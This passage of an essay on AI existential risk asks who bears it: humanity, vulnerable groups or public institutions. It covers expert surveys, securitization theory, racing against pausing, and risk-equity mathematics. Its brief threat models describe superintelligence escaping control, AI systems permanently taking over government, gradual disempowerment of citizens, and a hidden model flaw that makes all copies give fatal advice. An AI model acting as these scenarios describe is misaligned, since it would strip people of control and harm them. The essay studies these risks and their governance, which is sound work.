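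The chapter also objects to the 2013 paper's graph of world population over the last century. Bostrom remarks that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely register on it. He uses the graph to argue that an existential catastrophe is especially bad because it destroys the future, whatever it does to the population curve. The chapter objects that the graph reduces humanity to a data point that survived and moved on, and that Bostrom learns nothing else from these events. It does not accuse him of denying past suffering.

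There is a good deal to learn from past cases in which human groups were destroyed. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a database of research papers contained 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* describes a similar search in March 2020, which found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. It finds little sign that people working on existential risk had read the extensive research on the destruction of human groups.

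Many Indigenous writers say that their peoples have already lived through the end of their world. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte points out that colonialism brought Indigenous peoples most of what others now dread from climate change: ruined ecosystems, economic collapse, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte adds that stories about a coming climate dystopia can erase these peoples, some of whom see the present as already dystopian.

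The idea also recurs in Indigenous fiction and criticism. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘We’ve already survived an apocalypse’* (2020) describes how novelists such as Cherie Dimaline are changing science fiction. According to MediaCommons' *On Indigenous Futurism*, the novelist Rebecca Roanhorse argues that Indigenous people have survived the apocalypse and live with one foot in the darkness that ended their world and the other in hope for the future. The scholar Grace Dillon, quoted in Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism*, writes of a "post–Native Apocalypse world". In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) directly challenge the study of human extinction by asking, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?"

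These writers focus mostly on colonialism and the climate, but their point also applies to AI. A people's world includes its land, language, laws and family ties, and all of these can be destroyed while the human population keeps growing. The experience of colonised peoples also bears on Bostrom's claim that nobody can learn about existential risks by trial and error. The claim is true of extinction, which leaves no survivors, but less true of permanent disempowerment, since many peoples have lost control of their land and laws to more powerful newcomers. This history is an imperfect guide to AI, because colonisers were human and could sometimes be resisted or persuaded, but it is probably better than having none.

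Defenders of the classification reply that sorting disasters by scope doesn't rank their moral importance. Recording that one flood covered a village and another a province doesn't imply that the villagers' deaths mattered less. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that calling a global risk "endurable" does not mean it is acceptable or "not very serious".

This reply works for the categories alone, but the 2013 paper also ranks the risks, stating that at any given probability, a risk is more serious the greater its scope and severity. The ranking depends on the same assumptions as Bostrom's sum of 10¹⁶ future lives, which he describes as a simplified version of one class of moral theories. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still use the categories without the ranking.

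A catastrophe confined to one group can be a larger danger than extinction if it is much more likely. Counting only people alive today, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, while a 50% chance of a genocide that kills 20 million people amounts to 10 million.

Even a fair count of deaths may leave out the loss of a people, with its own language, art and history. If Frick is right that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake, the survival of a people may matter in a similar way.

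### Whom experts consider most vulnerable

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, published in June 2026, gives some idea of how experts think harm from AI would be distributed. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

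For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level started at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, and also covered harms that are harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and again on the assumption that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

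| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, five still had more than a 10% chance: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance. The risks overlap and may occur together, so adding these figures does not give the probability of at least one catastrophe.

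The scale of harm rates oppression "at global scale" as catastrophic but "apartheid-like conditions" as only severe, one level lower, a kind of ranking that critics of Bostrom will recognise. A genocide that killed 800,000 people would also rate as severe if experts judged it by the number of deaths.

The experts then rated seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, companies and other bodies that deploy AI, providers of computing power and data, AI users, "affected stakeholders" and governance actors. Affected stakeholders include members of the public, consumers and employees subject to decisions made with AI. Governance actors are governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts rated users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, and assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors.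 One expert explained that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

Saeri and colleagues note that in other industries, too, the people most vulnerable to a risk are normally not the ones responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. But binding standards, inspections and liability give those responsible a strong reason to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues consider comparable rules for AI new or missing.

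Some experts on the panel disagreed. One argued that users would suffer from attacks on AI systems but were not really exposed to them, because attackers target developers and deployers. Another doubted that AI could make the public much more vulnerable to misinformation, since people are already badly informed. A third compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible but are not themselves responsible for crime.

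The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy. They considered information and national security the most vulnerable overall:

| Sector | Median vulnerability | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including media and telecoms | 4–5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | 4–5 | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Similarly high | Fraud, security flaws, system failures |
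| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, unsafe reliance on AI |
| Accommodation and food, agriculture and manufacturing, arts | 2–3 | Job losses, discriminatory outputs |

The low scores mostly went to sectors that use less AI, so they are a poor guide to which people a catastrophe would hurt most. Agriculture employs many of the world's poorest people, and a pandemic or a failure of the payment system could ruin a farmer who has never used AI. Two experts wanted a higher score for the category that covers accommodation, food, and civic and religious organisations, one of them because of the attack on the Red Cross.

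All of these results are judgements by specialists in AI risk who have no proven record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, partly because they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

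The panel was also geographically unrepresentative. Of the 211 experts whose region was recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Jecker and colleagues' complaint about who speaks for humanity applies to this panel too.

The study's most important limitation is that it does not divide affected stakeholders by country, income or age. Its definition covers any entity "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs", which puts a wealthy investor in the same group as a refugee. The ratings support the claim that the public is more vulnerable than the AI industry, but they do not test whether poor people are more vulnerable than rich people, or minorities more than majorities. The study's only support for those claims is in its written comments.

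### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If the people already being harmed should be protected first, warnings about extinction could do harm by drawing attention and money away from them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made this argument in 2023, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Jecker and colleagues agree that dramatic warnings divert attention. They also report that MacAskill accepts that his outlook favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing existential risk.

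*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The experiments ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

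The main measures were how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised the score for AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Scores for AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

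One result did fit the distraction theory. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the impact participants expected from immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

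This is good evidence that a person can worry about extinction without worrying less about discrimination or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose, and seeing five headlines is very different from being lobbied for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual attention from the way institutions set agendas, fund research and regulate. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. To test that, researchers would need to follow budgets and laws over time.

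Campaigners may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that the public debate should not be "either-or".

Some measures could reduce both present harms and existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Misinformation is a plausible example, since Jecker and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories can help infectious diseases spread. A programme that gave people reliable health information in their own language would help them now and might also slow an engineered pandemic. The 2022 paper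 does not estimate the size of these effects, so it can't show that every present harm deserves priority on these grounds.

### With and without survivors

Unequal exposure matters most in a catastrophe that leaves survivors. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill a much larger share of the people in some regions. Survivors with savings, working hospitals and a functioning government could also recover sooner. A government would learn little about where to send vaccines or doctors from the total number of deaths.

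Some groups can be more exposed than others even in a permanent catastrophe. If a small group used AI to rule the world indefinitely, humanity as a whole would lose its potential, but the rulers and their favourites might live very well. The people they persecuted would bear most of the suffering.

Richer countries often also have selfish reasons to protect more exposed groups. If a clinic with no testing equipment misses the first cases of a new disease, the disease may reach countries with excellent hospitals before anyone there knows it exists.

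The position is weakest when the danger is extinction, since better clinics would save nobody from the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It could still be unfair that some people had made the decisions and profited beforehand, but only preventing the catastrophe would protect the most exposed people. Most of the world's people live outside the rich countries, so most of the people saved by prevention would too. Someone who cared only about poorer countries would therefore still have a strong reason to support it.

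## States and public institutions

On the last of the five positions, government itself bears the risk. This can mean a state, a democracy, or the courts, elections, ministries and public services through which people manage their common affairs. Many people depend on a government for protection, although some need to be protected from one. Like the permanent disempowerment of humanity, a catastrophe for these institutions could involve very few deaths, and elections might even continue but no longer change anything.

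A recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, led the government to take some services offline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told lawmakers AI tools had enabled the attack, although the authorities did not yet know who was behind it. Most of the damage from such an attack would not show up in a death count. If one lasted months, people without savings could lose their homes, and many others might stop trusting the state to pay what it owes.

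Institutions deserve separate attention partly because people rely on them to deal with every other danger. A government that cannot collect taxes or enforce its laws cannot run a vaccination campaign or inspect an AI laboratory. Self-government can also disappear while humans remain in control of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest thinking of human influence over civilisation as a number from 0 to 1, but add that this number doesn't show how the influence is distributed. If one ruling family commanded obedient AI systems, human influence might score highly on some measures even though democracy was gone.

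### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this *decisive* risk with *accumulative* risk. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

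Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

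Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so this one could recover too. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most governments survived it and most economies grew again. The scenario is more convincing as a route to global catastrophe than to permanent collapse.

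The two kinds of risk call for different precautions, though a government could take both. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

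### Why institutions serve people

Institutions could also fail people without breaking down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which governments become richer and more efficient but lose their reasons to care what citizens want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

Citizens influence a state most visibly through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for people may give citizens more influence. States need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and mostly obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

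AI could weaken this dependence in three areas:

- *Taxes.* If AI systems do most of the work, a state can live off the profits they generate, and has less reason to invest in its citizens.
- *Force.* Automated police and armies would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance could also stop a protest before it began.
- *Law.* AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complicated that people could not understand or challenge them without help from another AI system.

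A hypothetical example shows how the first change would weaken citizens' bargaining power. If taxes on wages provide 80% of a state's revenue and every worker strikes for a month, the state loses about 6.7% of its annual revenue. If they provide only 5%, the same strike costs the state about 0.4%, and the government would probably ignore the strikers if it could.

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they were strong beforehand. But Norway still needs human officials and police officers. A state that had automated those jobs as well would depend less on its people than any oil state has.

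Governments might automate their work even if nobody wanted the result. Automation would save money and give leaders more reliable control than human officials do. A state that kept humans in charge of its army or economy might also fall behind a rival that did not. Each step could seem sensible, and the companies that profited could use some of the money to lobby for the next one.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may enjoy low crime and good public services but have little say in how they are governed. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms. They also struggle to afford land and energy, because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues argue that absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

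Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, but in real societies people also organise, go to court, vote for different parties and sometimes riot. Jedlička expects such conflicts to slow, divert or reverse the process, and thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

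The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment will go smoothly. It is a weaker reason to expect that people will win, because automation would undermine strikes, protests and soldiers' refusals to obey orders. Opposition is therefore likely to be most effective early, when the state still needs people but the danger is harder to see.

### Whether institutions bear the risk themselves

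Gradual disempowerment can be used to test whether a state can be a victim in its own right. A state that has automated its army, tax office and courts could have a growing budget, secure borders and weakening rivals, while its citizens no longer have any influence over it. This outcome is a success if the state itself is the risk bearer, but a disaster if the state matters because of what it does for people. Anyone who considers it a catastrophe is therefore counting the loss to the citizens.

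The peaceful end of Czechoslovakia supports the same conclusion. The state ceased to exist at the start of 1993, after its leaders agreed to divide it into two countries. Its people still had governments, courts and pensions, so it would be odd to call this a catastrophe.

An institution can suffer damage before any particular person does. If a tax office dismisses everyone who understands the tax code because an AI system now handles it, taxpayers may notice nothing for years, until the system fails and nobody knows how to replace it. But the office loses a capacity when those staff leave, much as a company or an insurer can lose money.

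The loss of self-government is also hard to divide among individuals. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a citizen who loses any chance of affecting the result loses very little. But if every citizen loses that chance, the country is no longer a democracy. Adding up millions of tiny individual losses may therefore greatly understate the total loss.

It makes most sense to treat institutions as bearing risk on behalf of people, including people not yet born, and to measure damage to the institutions separately. Some people might extend Frick's argument about humanity and say that an old parliament or legal tradition is worth conserving for its own sake. That could be a reason to regret losing it, but hardly a reason to keep it once it had turned against the people it was meant to serve.

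### How a danger becomes a security issue

Governments often talk as if the state itself were what mattered, especially when they discuss security. *Securitization theory*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, explains how such talk can change policy. As *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes the theory, a *securitizing actor* declares that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, the thing to be protected, and calls for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

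For example, a president might tell the legislature that a hostile country is months away from superintelligence, and ask for powers to take over AI companies and keep their research secret. The president is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, the hostile country is the threat, and the legislature is the audience. If the legislature refuses, AI remains a matter for ordinary laws and budgets.

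The theory is about persuasion, so it does not settle whether a threat is real. An audience can be convinced of an imaginary danger or remain unconvinced of a real one.

The political scientist Nathan Sears used the theory to compare ways of thinking about threats to humanity. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argued that two established approaches, human security and national security, were poorly suited to these threats, and proposed a third that takes humankind as its referent object. Applied to AI, the three approaches look roughly like this:

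| Approach | Referent object | AI danger that stands out | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human security | Individual people | Losing work, health care, rights or physical safety | Protect and support the people affected |
| National security | One state | A rival gets more powerful AI first | Stay ahead, keep secrets and strengthen defences |
| Existential security | Humankind | AI that no state can control, or a war over AI | Agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them |

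Sears warned that the national approach could even worsen threats to humanity, because measures that protect one state from its rivals may increase the danger to everyone.

### Racing or holding back

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the national approach in a 2024 essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He therefore considered it a matter of national security that the United States lead. He also thought a lead would make everyone safer, because with a lead of a year or two over China, the United States could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous stage, whereas a lead of a month or two would leave no time for that.

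Critics of the essay replied that its strategy could help create the danger it described. If China believed the United States was about to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack first. Once officials regarded leadership as essential to national survival, they might never feel far enough ahead to slow down. During the Cold War, American leaders feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Jedlička makes a similar point about beliefs in general, using the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

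Critics also complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with almost no argument. If superintelligence is as expensive as he expects, very few countries can build it, which should make an agreement easier to monitor. His defenders doubted that governments would agree to a pause in time, and thought national security officials might be the only people powerful enough to impose serious precautions.

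Some invented numbers help to show where the two sides disagree. A state can race its rival, or both can agree to hold back. The table gives the probability of each outcome:

| Outcome | Race | Weak agreement | Agreement with good inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and destroys everyone | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| The rival wins and dominates the state | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| The state is lost either way | 20% | 27% | 12% |

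Racing poses less risk to a government's own state than a weak agreement does (20% versus 27%) but a higher risk of human extinction (10% versus 2%). A government that cares only about its own state should therefore prefer racing, while someone who cares only about extinction should prefer even the weak agreement. With good inspections, holding back is better than racing on both counts.

If the rival would impose a permanent tyranny on the whole world, the second row would be a catastrophe for humanity too, and racing would again beat a weak agreement. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning, since he believes a victory for the "free world" would protect people everywhere. But the calculation depends on the winner not abusing its own power. The main disagreements are therefore about whether inspections could work, how bad a rival's victory would be, and whether the leader would use its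 lead for safety.

In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Sears studied historical attempts to get great powers to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, which scholars call *macrosecuritization*. The cases included nuclear and biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Attempts tended to fail when great powers put national security first. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Sears counted the response to the ozone hole and the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation among the attempts that at least partly succeeded.

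Other scholars are less optimistic. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. There are also few cases, and cause and effect are hard to separate. Countries that already distrust each other are more likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate, so changing how they talk might not make them cooperate.

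### What leaders were protecting in 2026

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under humanity's control, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the appeal's demands, which include mandatory testing before release, common standards and a possible new institution under the United Nations. The appeal is not binding, and its 22 signatories do not include the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France.

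The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres argued in the same debate that governments with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibilities to humanity. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national security priority, but the two governments were discussing a channel for communicating about AI dangers ahead of a summit that week. Even a state that cares only about itself has reason to hold such talks if an accident could destroy both it and its rival.

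Burnham's statements combine several views of who or what needs protection from AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, wants elected governments to shape its future, and promises to keep people in Britain safe. These aims can conflict. An agreement between the United States and China might keep AI under human control while leaving elected governments elsewhere with almost no influence over it.

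Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for such patterns in 25 American texts from government agencies, technical organisations, experts and the press, including Aschenbrenner's essay. They marked the themes in each passage and counted how often two themes appeared together. The theme of an adversary appeared with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. Catastrophic harm appeared with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. This fits the idea that the threat people focus on affects the policies they choose, though the sample is small and the counts can't show which comes first. An agency that already favours military measures may be more likely to talk about adversaries.

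### Security in humanity's name

In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that making humanity the referent object could let a powerful group present its own interests as those of humanity and use the emergency to escape ordinary political limits. If the survival of the species is at stake, almost any measure can seem justified, and anyone who objects can look like a danger to everybody. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, which they think leads towards global surveillance and preventive policing.

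History gives some support to this worry. Hobson and Corry point out that people have committed great violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, often after deciding that their victims did not fully belong to either. National governments have also used security to justify secrecy and stronger executive power. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) describes similar fears about treating climate change as a security issue. To prevent an AI catastrophe, a government might ban independent research, search private computers or jail critics of its safety policy, while allowing nobody outside the government to assess the risk.

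One reply is that refusing to speak of humanity doesn't remove these dangers. Governments have cited national security to justify secrecy and surveillance for decades, and it gives leaders less reason to consider people in other countries. Suspicion of universal claims can also serve the powerful. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" partly resembles Hobson and Corry's warning, but he was the head of a leading AI power and was rejecting limits on it.

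More practically, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose taking the danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Governments already manage many serious risks through regulation, monitoring and safety margins, with public debate about the costs. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal mostly fits this model, since independent testing and incident reports do not require suspending civil rights. These measures would also give outsiders more information to challenge a government's claims.

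Hobson and Corry still have some concerns about describing dangers as risks rather than threats. Some risk always remains, whereas a threat can pass, so precautions against risk may spread into every part of life and never end. Ordinary politics may also be too slow if a superintelligence could escape control within days. A legislature could prepare for that case by approving narrow emergency powers in advance, with an expiry date and review by courts that have access to the evidence. These limits would work only while the courts and the legislature could still enforce them, which is another reason to protect those institutions before an emergency begins.

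## How the same danger measures differently for different bearers

A government that strengthens its courts before an emergency spends money it could have spent on hospitals, so it needs some way to compare dangers to different risk bearers. Invented dangers with known numbers make the comparison clearer than real ones. Take a world of 8.2 billion people and four possible results of advanced AI:

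- *A:* There is a 1% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. Otherwise nobody dies.
- *B:* Everyone relies on a personal AI medical adviser, and each adviser has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. The mistakes are independent, so one person's death makes nobody else's more likely.
- *C:* An attacker uses AI-designed weapons to kill every inhabitant of one nation of 82 million. This is certain to happen, and nobody elsewhere dies.
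- *D:* Nobody dies, but AI systems take over government everywhere and people can never get it back. This is also certain.

| Measure | A: 1% chance that everyone dies | B: separate 1% risks | C: one nation dies | D: self-government ends | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million | 82 million | 0 | A, B and C tie |
| Probability of extinction | 1% | Practically 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
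| Highest individual risk of death | 1% | 1% | 100% | 0 | C |
| Expected loss of future lives | 1% of them | Between almost none and 1% | Between almost none and 1% | None | A, or a tie |
| Loss of institutions | 1% chance of losing them all | Almost none | One nation's | Self-government everywhere | D |

D ranks last on four of the five measures and first on the other. A government that counted only deaths would spend nothing to prevent D. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival should fear A, while someone who thinks nobody should have to bear an extreme risk should fear C. A, B and C have the same expected deaths, and Bostrom's life-expectancy model, the source of the 97% threshold, gives the same result for A and B.

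The number of future lives lost depends on whether the population recovers. If people have too few children to replace themselves, a population that loses 1% of its members never makes up the loss. With the 30 billion future births in the projection that Thorstad cites, the expected loss would then be about 300 million future lives for each of A, B and C (assuming that the nation in C has typical ages and birth rates). But if the population always grows back to the most the Earth can support, B and C cause almost no loss in the long run. The expected loss from A is still 1% of future lives, which is 100 trillion on Bostrom's count of 10¹⁶.

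Replacing extinction with existential catastrophe in the second row would put D at the top, because D is certain to cause a permanent loss of self-government, which is an existential catastrophe. That doesn't prove that D is worse than A. If we measure the harm to people alive today by their well-being, D is worse only if living without self-government takes away more than 1% of the value of a person's life. The threshold is the same if we count future people, since D would make every later life worse and A has a 1% chance of preventing them all. If D also had only a 1% chance of happening, it would be worse than A only if life without self-government were worse than no life at all.

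The choice of bearer also affects how separate dangers combine. Deaths from separate recoverable disasters add up, but humanity has to survive every existential danger, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) found that people who had to divide a budget between such dangers spread it too evenly.

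### Equal risks and mass deaths

Two further preferences can lead even someone who counts only people alive today to judge some of A, B and C worse than others. *Risk equity* is a preference for spreading a given total of risk more evenly across people. It favours A and B, in which everyone faces the same 1% risk of death, over C, in which 82 million people face certain death and everyone else is safe.

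*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once when the expected number of deaths is the same. A planner has this preference if each additional death adds more to the social loss than the one before, which makes a small chance of an enormous death toll worse than a certain, moderate one. Such a planner prefers C, in which exactly 82 million people die. B is almost as good, because with so many independent risks the toll would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 82 million. A is by far the worst, because it leads to either no deaths or 8.2 billion.

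In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney was the first to formally define the preference for equal risks and the preference for avoiding catastrophes, and he proved that they conflict. If people's risks are independent, making them more equal always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. A planner who cares only about the number of deaths, and who always favours more equal risks, must therefore prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a fixed number equal to its average.

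The reason is easiest to see with two people. Let their risks of dying be p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger. If the risks are independent, the chance that both people die is p₁ × p₂. Now move an amount of risk δ from the person in more danger to the person in less, without reversing which of them is worse off. The chance that both die becomes

(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

The amount moved is at most half the gap between the two risks, so the last term is positive and the chance that both people die rises. The chance that both survive rises by the same amount. Suppose one person has a 1/2 risk of dying and the other a 1/4 risk. The chance that both die is 12.5%. If each instead has a 3/8 risk, that chance is about 14.1%. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in both cases.

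In the same way, moving from C to B makes the risks equal but the death toll slightly less predictable. Keeney's theorem holds here, but the conflict it describes hardly matters, because the toll in B would typically differ from 82 million by only about 9,000. Few people would reject a much fairer distribution of risk to avoid so small a variation. In a large population, independent risks produce a predictable death toll, and a catastrophe on the scale of A requires risks that strike many people together.

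### When risks strike together

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend Keeney's theorem to correlated risks. For two people, the chance that both die is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their risks. It is 0 if the risks are independent, positive if they tend to strike together, and negative if one person's death makes the other's less likely. Making the two risks more equal raises p₁p₂, as in Keeney's theorem, but it may also change ρ. The table compares several ways of equalising the risks in the two-person example:

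| Risks | Correlation | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 3/8 each | −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0% |

If the equal risks are fully correlated, the chance that both people die is 3/8, three times the original 1/8. If they are as negatively correlated as possible, both people cannot die. With a correlation of about −0.07, the distribution of deaths is the same as at the start, so equalizing the risks does not make it more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues show more generally that, for two people, greater equality makes the distribution more catastrophic only if the new correlation is above a critical level, which it always is if the correlation stays the same or rises.

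A footnote in their paper gives an example that fits AI well. A better navigation system can make driving risks more equal by helping the worst drivers most, but if a software fault can crash every car on the same day, the system also makes the risks more correlated. Likewise, if the medical advisers in B make mistakes independently, about 82 million people die. If they are all copies of one model, and a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of making every copy give fatal advice at once, B becomes A. Each patient's risk is the same in both cases, so tests that measure only how often an adviser harms its user could miss the difference.

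Bernard and colleagues also find that, for a population of any size and any given set of individual risks, the distribution of deaths is most catastrophic when the risks are fully correlated and least catastrophic when the death toll varies as little as possible. A is therefore the most catastrophic way for everyone to face a 1% risk, and C is the least catastrophic way to have 82 million expected deaths.

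C is extremely unequal, but a small change would remove the inequality without making the toll less predictable. Suppose the world consists of 100 nations of 82 million people each, and the attacker picks one at random. Everyone now faces a 1% risk, and the toll is still exactly 82 million. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give a less extreme example, in which a hurricane may destroy either of two equally large cities. The government can protect one city completely or halve the risk to both. The probability of each death toll is the same either way, so halving both risks is fairer and no more catastrophic. Making risks more equal conflicts much less with avoiding catastrophe when people's risks are negatively correlated, as they are when a disaster in one place rules out a disaster in another.

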